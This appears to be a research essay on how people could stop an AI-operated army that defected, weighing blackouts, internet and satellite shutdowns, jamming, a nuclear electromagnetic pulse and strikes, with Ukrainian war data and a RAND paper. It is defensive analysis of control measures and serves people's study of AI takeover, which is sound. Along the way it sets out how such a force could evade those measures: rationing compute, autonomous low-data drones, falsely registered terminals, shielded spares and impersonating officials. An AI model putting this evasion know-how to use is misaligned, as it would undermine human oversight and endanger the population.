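Russia's large military has struck Ukraine's grid for four years without bringing it down, though the grid could still fail this winter. People who had just lost most of their army would probably have far fewer missiles than Russia.

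The campaign hasn't stopped Ukraine's drones either, and they still carry out most of the country's strikes. The army's vehicles run mainly on diesel. Russia knocked out Ukraine's only working refinery and attacked its fuel depots, but imports of petrol and diesel rose by 8.3 percent in 2025, to 8.2 million tonnes, according to OSW. Generators pushed demand up further in the winter. A force built around drones can evidently keep fighting with a half-ruined grid if others keep supplying it with fuel.

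Ukraine's neighbours sold it electricity and fuel, foreign governments gave it air defences, and human crews repaired its power lines. AI-operated forces that stopped obeying might have no such allies, and if they couldn't do the repairs themselves or compel people to do them, they would recover from the same damage much more slowly. People might also still have staff in the control rooms who could cut the power, an option Russia lacks in Ukraine.

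### Who would run out first

Suppose a whole region loses power at once and nobody receives new fuel. The range for the data centre's tanks comes from the generator comparison above, and two days is the middle of that range. The stocks and endurance times for everyone else are assumptions chosen to show how this comparison works.

| | Endurance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI site, every chip running | 2 days | Diesel tanks on site |
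| AI site, a tenth of its chips running | 20 days | The same fuel, burned more slowly |
| Drone unit launching 100 small drones a day | 33 days | One 200-litre drum of diesel |
| City water supply | 1 day | Assumed |
| Hospitals | 4 days | Assumed |
| Human-run military base | 14 days | Assumed |

If the AI side needs every chip, its data centre stops on day 2, and the human bases can fight on for another 12 days. By day 2 the city has been without water for a day, but the hospitals are still working. On these numbers the blackout helps the humans, but they have to capture or disconnect the data centre before they turn the grid back on for the city, because restoring power would revive the data centre too.

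If the AI side rations its computing, the result reverses and a blackout would help the AI side. The site lasts 20 days, while the human bases last 14. The water supply and the hospitals fail long before either, which could itself be a catastrophe for the population. The drone unit is still flying on day 33 if it had stockpiled 3,300 drones.

Larger human fuel stocks would help only partly. With 30 days of fuel, the bases would outlast the rationed data centre by 10 days, but the city around them would still have lost its water on the first day. Disconnecting only the AI site would help much more, because the water supply, hospitals and bases would keep their normal power. People could then wait out the 20 days, as long as they also stopped the tankers. If the data centre had its own gas plant, they would lose this advantage until someone closed the gas supply too.

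Cutting the power does not stop the drones quickly in any of these cases. Like bombing the data centre, it removes only the large models that plan for them.

### Which side needs electricity more

Some people who write about AI takeover think the AI would be more vulnerable than humans to losing electricity. Computers stop when their power runs out, whereas people lived without electricity for nearly all of their history. An AI that killed or drove away the workers who run the grid would soon lose its own power. On this view, an AI has to avoid open war until it has built an energy supply that doesn't depend on people.

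*AI Takeover Failsafes* accepts the argument for now. It rates a worldwide grid shutdown as workable but "closing fast", and says one would put billions of people at immediate risk. It expects the advantage to end in 10 to 20 years, when robots can maintain solar panels and batteries by themselves. It gives no calculation for that estimate, and faster progress in robotics could bring the date forward.

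The two sides disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Humanity could survive without electricity for far longer than any existing AI could. But a government that has to feed cities and supply an army probably couldn't last nearly as long as humanity could, and a force that had defected would only have to outlast that government.

In a war lasting weeks, the AI side wouldn't need robots that can maintain a solar farm for decades, because panels can work for months with little attention and often last 25 years or more. The chips would probably wear out first, and they are much harder to make than panels. With the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day, about 2,500 square metres of panels would charge 10,000 small drones a day, and about four hectares, with batteries for the night, would run one copy of the 80-terabyte model. So a small AI-operated force could do without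 the grid long before AI systems became self-sufficient, if someone installed the panels and batteries beforehand. Armies already have good reason to install them, to keep their bases powered during attacks like Russia's.

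## Cutting communications

A small force with its own solar panels would still need to know where to go and what to attack. Most drones now get this information from human crews over a data link. After a defection, it would come from large models in data centres or from other machines. Cutting those links would kill nobody directly, and water pumps and hospitals can run longer without the internet than without power. But people need to communicate too, and armies in Ukraine have spent more than four years learning to fight with bad connections.

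### What the links carry

The table shows what an AI-operated force would lose without its data links.

| Function | If links fail | What can continue on board |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by large models | No new orders arrive | Missions loaded beforehand |
| Coordination between units | Stops, except at short range | Timetables and rules agreed in advance |
| Shared targeting | Each machine has only its own sensors | Attacks on fixed targets, or on targets in view |
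| Software updates | Stop | The last version installed |
| Navigation | Gets worse if jamming also blocks satellite positioning | Comparing camera images with stored maps |
| Steering onto the target | Stops if a remote operator does it | Image recognition |

In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, cut off two dozen unmanned US Navy boats and left them adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Business Recorder's *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. Boats able to follow their last orders without a connection might have kept going. In tests that April, Starlink had also struggled to carry enough data to control several boats and drones at once, NDTV reported, citing a Navy document.

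A force needs less data when its machines can do more on their own. A drone steered by live video at 3 megabits per second would send about 450 megabytes during a 20-minute flight. An autonomous drone might need only one short message before launch, with a target, a route and a small picture. These are rough assumptions, but the autonomous drone would need far less data.

| | Data per flight | Data for 10,000 flights a day |
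|---|---|---|
| Steered by live video | 450 megabytes | 4,500 gigabytes |
| Target and route sent before launch | 0.1 megabytes | 1 gigabyte |

If people cut 99.9 percent of the capacity that the video flights need, 4.5 gigabytes a day would remain. That is enough to steer ten drones by video, or to send all 10,000 autonomous drones their orders several times over. Reports and pictures sent back by the drones would use more capacity. Still, an incomplete shutdown could ground a remotely piloted fleet while barely affecting an autonomous one.

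Cutting links early could also limit how far a defection spreads. If it spreads through a software update, machines disconnected in time will not receive it. But disconnecting a unit would block repaired software and orders to stop, so commanders who still hoped to regain control of it would have a reason to leave its link open.

### A global internet shutdown

Vermeer's RAND paper examines whether the United States could shut down the whole internet to stop a rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. It considers three layers of the internet, which a government could attack together.

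The first is routing, the system by which the internet's roughly 200,000 separately run networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But one government would need to control nearly all those companies at once, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. Monitoring systems elsewhere might automatically reverse the abrupt change. A capable AI could also set up new routes through smaller networks.

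The naming system translates the names people type into the numeric addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run its top level, most of them American and the others in allied countries, so Vermeer considers it the easier target. Shutting it down would still work slowly, because many networks keep their own copies of the directory, and most lookups would not fail for about a day. An AI could store the numeric addresses and avoid needing the naming system at all. Of the three approaches, this one seems the most likely to hurt people more than it hurts the AI.

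The third layer is physical and includes more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and governments would have to agree almost unanimously. Vermeer judges a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time. A partial one could slow traffic badly and isolate some regions, but private lines and satellites would keep working.

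Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet to coordinate them.

A defected army is easier to isolate in one way, because most of its machines are in one country. But armies have their own radios, cables and satellite channels, and a force that used those might hardly be affected by the loss of the public internet. A shutdown would probably be more useful for keeping the AI systems from moving abroad. Sending the 80-terabyte model from the section on data centres over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 18 hours. With 99.9 percent of that capacity removed, it would take two years. Even an incomplete shutdown could therefore prevent the AI systems from copying a very large model abroad, if they had not already done so, but it could not be relied on to block battle orders, which require far less data.

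### What governments can switch off at home

Governments have far more control inside their own borders, where they license the operators and can send officials to the operators' offices. Egypt cut off almost all its internet for about five days in early 2011. The Taliban did the same to Afghanistan for about two days in autumn 2025, and much of the phone service failed too, which disrupted banks and flights. When Iran cut off nearly the whole country during the protests of January 2026, some people still sent out videos through smuggled Starlink terminals, which the authorities tried to jam.

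Since 2025, Russia has repeatedly switched off mobile internet in whole regions to hinder Ukrainian drones, which can use phone networks as a data link. The drones have continued to hit refineries deep inside Russia, so the shutdowns have at best made the attacks harder.

Russia also hurt its own army by restricting Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers relied on. According to United24 Media, military bloggers complained that the restrictions, which began on 9 February 2026, had badly damaged coordination between front-line units already short of satellite internet.

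In a typical national shutdown, the government cuts off its citizens while its own security forces keep their separate networks. After a defection, the AI-operated forces would have the military networks, and the government might be organising its defence over ordinary phones. A shutdown order would mostly cut off the people trying to resist, unless officials could exempt the networks they needed. The order would also depend on network operators that still had human staff running their control rooms.

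### When an army loses its satellite internet

Two armies lost satellite internet service in 2026, and both cases show how selective a cut-off can be.

Russian forces had acquired thousands of Starlink terminals that they were not supposed to have. In early February, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX switched off every terminal in the country that was not on a "white list" approved by the Ukrainian defence ministry, according to a BBC report carried by The Star (2026). OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026) adds that Ukrainian forces had few serious problems because they had registered most of their terminals in time.

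The Insider reported that the Russian army could still communicate, but made decisions more slowly and had particular trouble hitting moving targets behind the front. In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian officer said that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept.

According to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*, Russian infantry assaults fell by 20 to 30 percent and daily clashes dropped from 180–200 to 130–160. The Insider reports a steeper fall, from 338 clashes on 1 February to no more than 200 a day over the following week. But 338 was well above the usual level, and OSW dates the cut-off to 5 February, after the decline had begun. The Telegram restrictions further complicate the comparison.

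Ukraine gained ground as well. A Pentagon inspector general's report, described in Euromaidan Press' *Pentagon*, linked the cut-off to an offensive that retook about 400 square kilometres. It quoted American defence intelligence as finding Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s quiet counteroffensive took 745 square km. Russia’s dead Starlink is how* (2026) credits the collapse of Russian communications with turning a local push into a six-month advance. That push had begun three days before the Russians lost their connections. Ukraine had armoured units ready to use the gap, and a government facing a defected army would need a similar force at hand.

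The Russians adapted quickly, though their substitutes were worse. Within days, OSW reported, they were sending terminals for Russian satellites to the front in large numbers and making more use of mesh networks, in which each device passes signals on to the next. They also hurried to launch a new satellite system. By the end of August, its 12 working satellites provided two windows of connectivity over Ukraine, for up to an hour and a half per day, according to ISW (2026), an American institute that tracks the war. This is nearly useless for steering a drone by video, but it would be enough for an autonomous force, because a 1.5-megabit connection could carry the orders for the 10,000 flights in the calculation above in 90 minutes.

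In October, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's own service. It did so without warning and at the request of the White House, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). On 14 October, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connections above 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit fell to 60–80 kilometres per hour the next day and then rose again. Drones that had to fly slowly to stay connected were easier to shoot down.

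*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that on the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 percent below the previous month's average. The figure comes from a volunteer count of a single day, so it may overstate the lasting effect. One commander told reporters that his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. SpaceX lifted the limits on 24 October, but they were back by 12 November, and they also made Russian drones harder to intercept (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites military sources who said that in late November the limits still applied over Russian-occupied territory, where they caused heavy drone losses and forced units to cancel missions.

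A satellite operator can evidently restrict one army's service by account, location or speed within hours and leave everyone else connected. Of all the ways to cut communications, this comes closest to hurting only the AI side. A government could ask the operator for a whitelist of only those terminals in human hands.

The operator would have to agree, and for most countries the operator is a foreign company that answers to a foreign government. People would also have to be running the satellite network, and the list of human terminals would have to be accurate. Kuragina writes that Ukraine had around 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025 and that only half had come through official channels. AI systems that had managed an army's equipment records could have registered some of their own terminals as human ones, or could later capture terminals that people were using.

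### Jamming, and drones that resist it

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. Human units can do it with equipment on a truck, without any company's consent. But it works only within a limited area, it often interferes with the jammer's own side, and the noise reveals where the jammer is. Both armies in Ukraine have also found ways around it.

Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them as they fly. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, these drones have a range of over 30 kilometres and helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region untenable by March 2025. A Russian developer said in September 2025 that Russia was making more than 50,000 a month (RBC-Ukraine). In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his country was still "catching up" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026).

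Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its central purchasing agency in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). It received almost as many between January and April 2026, or more than 86,000 a month. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

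In a defected force, a computer at the other end of the cable would steer the drone, perhaps from a vehicle, and it would have to be within a few tens of kilometres of the target. Human troops could look for these control vehicles, as Russian and Ukrainian troops now look for each other's drone pilots. The vehicle could carry far more computing power than a small drone can, but it would still need its own link to receive orders from a data centre, and people could try to cut that link.

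The other way to overcome jamming is to put the guidance on board the drone. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported in June that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand, while neural networks recognised the target and steered the last stretch. By August, more Ukrainian drones could finish an attack after jamming cut the link to the operator (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) found that onboard AI could navigate, recognise targets and correct course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator.

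Long-range weapons are becoming harder to jam too. Russia has fitted some of its Geran attack drones with stored images of the terrain, so they depend less on satellite positioning (Murdoch 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Its guided bombs became much more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026).

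Jamming therefore seems to be becoming less useful. It works well against drones that need a pilot, but a military automated enough to be dangerous if its AI defected would probably have bought drones that tolerate jamming, because its human enemies would have jammed any that didn't.

### Separate units that still fight

If people did cut most of the links, the AI-operated force would break up into many units, each with its last orders, its own sensors and the ammunition it carried. Each unit could still kill people, but the units would find it much harder to concentrate an attack, shift reserves or send supplies to the right place. A human force could try to defeat them one at a time.

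Units that lost contact with each other might still cooperate better than scattered human troops would. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so each could predict fairly well what the others would do. They could also carry plans for losing contact that are far more detailed than any officer could memorise. This advantage would shrink over days as the units saw different things and the shared plan went out of date. The small models that now fit on a drone are also poor at noticing when a plan no longer makes sense.

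Human soldiers cope better with isolation in that respect. A platoon that has lost its radio can still work out that the bridge it was told to hold no longer matters, and it can send a messenger or use a field telephone. But the government would also have to warn cities, move supplies and find out which of its own units are still loyal, all in the first days, when confusion is greatest. If it has just shut down its own phone networks, the shutdown may hurt it more than the machines.

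With 2026 technology, cutting military links would probably favour the humans, as long as they kept some communications of their own and attacked during the disruption. In Russia's case, the worst disruption lasted days or weeks. As larger models come to fit in vehicles, the machines will depend less on outside contact, and cutting links could come to favour them instead.

A force that has lost its communications is also hard to stop by agreement or by capturing its data centres. Even if people retook the data centres, or the AI systems there agreed to give up, someone would still have to get the order to stop to every isolated unit. Units that never received it could keep attacking until they ran out of fuel or ammunition.

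## A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that could burn out circuits over a large area, without the blast or heat reaching anyone below. Burned-out circuits would stop even a machine that has lost contact with its commanders. This high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the most drastic option in Vermeer's RAND paper. It would hit people's electronics as well as the AI side's, and the limited evidence suggests that it would damage power grids more reliably than computers.

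### How the pulse works

The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons off atoms in the upper atmosphere. The moving electrons send a strong electromagnetic wave towards the ground, and the wave creates a voltage in any metal it meets, as a radio signal does in an aerial.

*High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, describes the pulse in three stages. The first rises in 2.5 billionths of a second to as much as 50,000 volts per metre and threatens electronics. The second is weaker and resembles nearby lightning. The third lasts from one second to several minutes and affects the grid like a severe solar storm. Its field, at tens of volts per kilometre, is about a million times weaker than that of the first stage.

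The slow component can disrupt power grids because their lines are so long. In a field of 50 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre line could pick up 10,000 volts, which would push unwanted current through the transformers at its ends. That current can overheat the transformers or collapse the voltage across a whole region. A drone's wiring is far too short to pick up much from the slow field, but a one-centimetre antenna in the fast field picks up about 500 volts, which Vermeer says could permanently damage small electronics.

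The best-known observation dates from 9 July 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon over the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, the pulse knocked out streetlights and phone service in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away. A sceptical 2003 paper, *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, cites the lack of damage to Hawaii's power and communications as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the failures were few and the islands kept their electricity. The paper also found no reports of outages from Soviet tests, but later accounts from Kazakhstan describe a burnt-out telephone line and a damaged power cable.

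No country has tested a nuclear weapon at high altitude since 1962, and electronics have become more delicate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Study probes risks to power plants from electromagnetic pulse* explains that modern equipment relies on semiconductors and often runs at lower voltages, so it can absorb less of a surge. The effects seen in Hawaii are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a drone or an AI chip.

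### How many explosions it would take

One explosion can affect more than 1 million square kilometres, but the field is less than half its peak strength over most of that area. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea, would get more than three-quarters of the peak. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions.

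For a global attack, he gives a deliberately extreme example in which the pulse has to cover a tenth of the world's land:

- The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, and a tenth of that is 15 million.
- One explosion covers 100,000 square kilometres at high strength.
- 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The number would fall if a weaker field did enough damage, but nobody knows whether it would.

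An attack on a defected army would need far fewer explosions. If the army's bases and data centres lay in three regions of 100,000 square kilometres each, three explosions could cover them all. But each pulse would also cover everything around those sites. If the sites in one region took up 100 square kilometres, 99.9 percent of the land under the strongest field would belong to somebody else.

Vermeer sets four conditions for using a pulse. It must damage enough of the electronics the AI needs, and enough suitable weapons must be available. The pulse must also weaken the AI more than it weakens people's ability to respond, and it must not provoke other nuclear powers into a massive counterattack. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to be global.

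### Damage to data centres and drones

A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field inside tenfold (20 decibels). At the peak, equipment inside would be exposed to 5,000 volts per metre instead of 50,000, and the one-centimetre antenna would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. Many modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity, which would help in a pulse.

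EPRI's laboratory tests partly support this. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, reported that grid electronics exposed directly to the field were less susceptible than expected, and that control buildings with metal on all six sides protected them adequately. But simulated surges in lines and cables reached higher voltages than expected, and equipment failed at lower voltages than expected.

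A data centre needs thick power cables and cooling equipment, some of it outdoors, so metal walls alone would not protect it. Its long-distance data cables are less of a problem because optical fibre doesn't conduct electricity. Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* finds that many operators have overlooked the risk and done nothing about it. Researchers do not appear to have published any pulse test of AI servers. A reasonable guess is that many servers would survive, but the site would lose its grid supply and perhaps some of its cooling.

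A pulse would then mostly act by cutting off grid power, and the site would switch to its generators. In the earlier example, the fuel lasted two days, or 20 if the AI side rationed its computing. The generators might fail too. *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017), a report by the EMP Commission, which Congress set up, warns that generators, battery backup and renewable energy equipment are also vulnerable. Hospitals and water companies use the same kinds of backup.

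Drones are even harder to assess, because there seem to be no published tests of them either. By the simple rule above, ten centimetres of exposed wire would pick up 5,000 volts at the peak, though the real figure depends on the wire's direction, the shielding around it and the design of the device. A cheap drone with a plastic body could well fail, but it would be much more likely to survive inside a closed metal container. Unplugging equipment also helps. The American government's *EMP Protection Guidelines* (CISA, 2019) include disconnecting power and data lines in their cheapest level of protection. AI systems that expected a pulse could cheaply store spare machines unplugged in metal containers.

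Some military equipment already has much better protection. The EMP Commission says the Pentagon made major efforts to ensure that the country's leaders could still command its nuclear forces after a pulse, while the government relied on deterrence to protect civilian infrastructure. The protection may not extend far beyond those forces. *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report* (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2018) concluded that the military, like civil society, is mostly unprepared for severe electromagnetic threats. The report came from experts convened by the US Air Force's university and does not represent the Pentagon's official view.

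A defected force that relied on cheap drones could lose many of the drones it had in the open but keep its hardened command posts and any equipment stored in metal enclosures. A pulse would do the most damage if it came before the AI systems had prepared. But such preparation is an ordinary military precaution, and human commanders might have approved it.

### The dispute over the power grid

American experts disagree widely about what a pulse would do to the grid. The EMP Commission says that a nationwide blackout could plausibly last a year or longer and that an extended blackout could kill a large fraction of the population. But EPRI reached a much milder conclusion in 2019, after a three-year study supported by more than 60 utilities. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that one explosion could black out several states,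 but that the findings do not support the idea of nationwide blackouts lasting for years.

EPRI combined computer models of the surges with laboratory tests of digital protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong. It found that a moderately powerful fast pulse could damage or disrupt about 5 percent of the transmission-line relays in one of the country's large interconnected grids, and a more severe one about 15 percent. It did not expect immediate, widespread damage to transformers, but found that broken electronics could seriously slow recovery from a blackout caused by the pulse's slow component.

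The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, which produced the 2018 report, disputed these findings in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019). Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions.

| | EPRI's 2019 study | EMP Commission and the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Number of explosions | One | Possibly several |
| Peak of the slow field | 35 volts per kilometre | 85 volts per kilometre, based on Soviet test data |
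| Relay tests | Failures began at a higher voltage | Failures began at about a third of that voltage |
| What they considered | Transmission lines and substations | The whole grid and the services that depend on it |
| Possible blackout | Several states | The whole country, for a year or longer |

The task force also compared EPRI's results with the August 2003 blackout, which began when overgrown trees touched power lines. That blackout cut off more than 70,000 megawatts of demand and left about 50 million people without power. EPRI's model predicted that a nuclear pulse over the same eastern grid would cut off only about 40 percent as much demand, even though it would disrupt equipment at thousands of points at once. This is a good reason to doubt the model's estimate of how far a blackout would spread, but it is little help in judging how long repairs would take.

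Both sides have interests in the outcome. The task force accused EPRI of a history of producing science that suits the utilities that fund it. The commission's mandate was to assess this one threat, and it rejected a classified 2014 report by an intelligence committee as "factually erroneous". Horton has disputed the claim that nine in ten Americans would die, telling Utility Dive that EPRI's research "didn't show that". But EPRI had not studied power stations, local distribution or water supplies, and Power Magazine reported that EPRI considered its own findings on the fast component inconclusive.

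EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) repeated the transformer calculations for 11 notional locations, using 89 models of how transformers heat up instead of five. With a peak slow field of 50 volts per kilometre, the worst location put eight large transformers at risk. A field that peaked at 35 volts per kilometre put 49 at risk, because it covered a much larger area and changed over time. The peak field, which the two sides had argued about most, is therefore an incomplete guide to the damage. EPRI still considers the immediate loss of hundreds of transformers unlikely, but it did not test the commission's 85 volts per kilometre or more than one explosion.

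The results for power stations are more worrying. Oak Ridge researchers measured how ordinary radio and television signals entered buildings at a hydroelectric plant and on the laboratory's own campus, then used models to scale the signals up to a nuclear pulse. They found more vulnerabilities than they had expected, especially in exposed systems outside the main buildings. Sandia National Laboratories has been testing power-station circuit breakers (*EMP Testing of UL489 Circuit Breakers*).

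The effect on the grid as a whole is still uncertain. *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023) says effects are difficult to predict because experimental data is lacking, and *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) still describes the American grid's vulnerability as "not well known". The campaign group Secure the Grid still warns, in *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), that even a solar storm could collapse the grid and kill millions.

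EPRI's case against mass transformer failure from a single explosion looks fairly strong. Its estimate of the blackout is weaker because it left out so much of the system. An attack on a defected army might require several explosions over one country, which could be considerably worse than anything EPRI modelled.

### Which side would lose more

A pulse is unattractive under both EPRI's findings and the commission's. If EPRI is right, most of the blackout would be regional and repairable, and a data centre with metal walls and a few weeks of rationed fuel might outlast it. If the commission is right, the pulse would be more likely to stop the AI side's computers, but it could also destroy the society the government was trying to save.

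There is a narrow range between those outcomes in which the AI side's machines fail and people's essential services mostly survive. Military hardening narrows that range further, because the AI side may have inherited the protected equipment. The pulse would not harm soldiers with rifles, who could keep fighting, but their radios and supply trucks might not work.

A pulse would also damage tools people need for the other options. A grid operator can reconnect a data centre once people have recaptured it, but can't switch a burnt-out control system back on. Starfish Prime added radiation to the space around the Earth and disabled several satellites over the following months. A similar explosion now could harm the satellite networks a government would want to keep for its own units.

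Vermeer thinks that when authorities know where the targets are, they would probably do better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region than to use a pulse. They would know many of a defected army's sites. A pulse makes more sense if people have already lost the control rooms and the force is far from any city, at sea or in a desert, with most of its machines unshielded. Even then, the weaker part of the field could reach towns hundreds of kilometres away.

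Oak Ridge notes that a microwave generator on a truck, an aircraft or a large drone can now direct a pulse at one target without a nuclear explosion. Such weapons lack the global reach that Vermeer required, but they would pass the test of relative harm much more easily. Getting one close enough to a guarded site would be difficult, and metal walls would weaken its pulse too.

### Nuclear weapons and foreign governments

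A shortage of nuclear weapons would mainly prevent a global attack. Vermeer assumes that the United States could find enough for a limited set of targets, such as all of one nation's data centres. Against a defected army, supply would matter less than whether people still controlled the weapons and could launch them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Any other government would have to ask one of them for a nuclear explosion above its own citizens.

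Foreign governments might mistake the explosion for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer expects that an attack crippling other countries' infrastructure would look exactly like a pre-emptive strike without communication and credible signals beforehand. A government that exploded a weapon over its own territory would have a better explanation, but other nuclear powers would probably detect the launch or the explosion before they heard it, and might have only minutes to decide what the event meant.

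Other nuclear powers also have reasons to suspect an attack. During the Cold War, according to the EMP Commission, the main American worry was that the Soviet Union would use a pulse to cut leaders off from their nuclear forces and so prevent retaliation. The commission's *Foreign Views of Electromagnetic Pulse Attack* (2017) reports that Russian and Chinese analysts believe the United States has plans for such an attack. The risk could be greater in Europe, where few countries could use a pulse at home without damaging a neighbour's electronics, because a pulse covering 1 million square kilometres would reach across almost twice the area of France.

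The government could warn other nuclear powers before detonating the weapon, but they would have to believe that the caller was human and still in charge, even though the caller's army had just stopped obeying. AI systems able to imitate officials could send a contradictory message, or intercept the warning and use it to shield their machines. If the defected forces held nuclear weapons, restraint by other countries would not be enough to prevent a nuclear strike, because those forces might fire before the pulse could disable them.

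## Withholding labour and supplies

People could also refuse to work for the forces that had defected. Mechanics would stop repairing the machines, drivers would stop delivering fuel, and factory workers would stop building drones and ammunition. Companies and governments still under human control would stop selling parts to these forces. This option would leave factories and power stations intact and would probably harm people less than any other. But it would be slow, and it would work only if the forces ran out of something they needed before they could do the repairs, deliveries and manufacturing themselves.

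Strikes have defeated soldiers before. In March 1920 troops occupied Berlin in an attempted coup, the Kapp Putsch. Workers began a general strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate, so the plotters could not run a government, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems could do their own office work, so a strike against them would have to cut off physical supplies.

### What a month of fighting uses up

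Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and its monthly use has since risen to about 300,000. Most attack drones fly only once. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) estimates that 60 to 80 percent of strikes by small first-person-view drones fail to destroy their target, mostly because of jamming and armour. Reusable machines don't last long either. Ukraine shot down 24,000 Russian copter drones in August (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*), and one Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

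The chips in data centres wear out far more slowly. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, says they last about five to seven years. The table uses these figures to give a rough estimate of what a force fighting on the scale of the war in Ukraine would need to replace each month. The estimate assumes that every small drone flies once and has four motors, and that chips fail at an even rate.

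| Item | Used up in a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | 300,000 | Ukraine's current use |
| Batteries and warheads | 300,000 of each | One per drone |
| Electric motors | 1.2 million | Four per drone |
| Long-range attack drones | 7,200 | Russia's launches in spring 2026, 240 a day |
| Ground robots | 60 to 150 per brigade | Losses in one Ukrainian brigade |
| Data-centre chips | 1.2 to 1.7 percent of the stock | Lifetime of five to seven years |

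If AI guidance raised the success rate of small drones from 30 to 60 percent, the force would need half as many for the same number of hits. It would still need a great deal of new equipment every month, but a lack of new chips would hardly affect it for a year or more.

### The work that people still do

An AI-operated force that stopped obeying would not need human pilots, who make up much of the workforce behind today's robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that ground robots save few personnel overall because people operate them remotely.

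Mechanics would be harder to replace. Ground robots need repair teams near the front. Euromaidan Press's *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* lists shortages of spare parts among the problems holding these robots back. OSW found that one branch of Ukraine's armed forces used more than 250 drone models, some made in home workshops. A force with a few standard designs would be much easier for robots to maintain.

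Machines are quickly taking over deliveries. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). In one regiment, robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries. But Bidochko reports that automating loading and unloading is still a priority for the near future, so people evidently do much of that work by hand.

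Factories depend on people too. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which can't do much useful work. Building 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that output in every major sector would still fall to zero if people stopped working in it. Tractors, for example, make farmers far more productive but still need farmers to run them.

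Many drones and drone parts come from abroad. China made 98 percent of the light drones that Ukraine imported in 2024, and about 90 percent of the optical fibre on the market for cable-guided drones, according to OSW. Russia buys most of its engines for jet-powered drones from China, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. A foreign supplier could therefore do more to stop a defected force than the force's own government could. But OSW doubts that a Chinese embargo on Ukraine alone would have much effect, because most of the goods arrive through third countries such as Poland. If AI-operated forces were embargoed, goods would reach them in the same way unless nearly every trading country joined the embargo and checked who the real buyers were.

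### How long stockpiles would last

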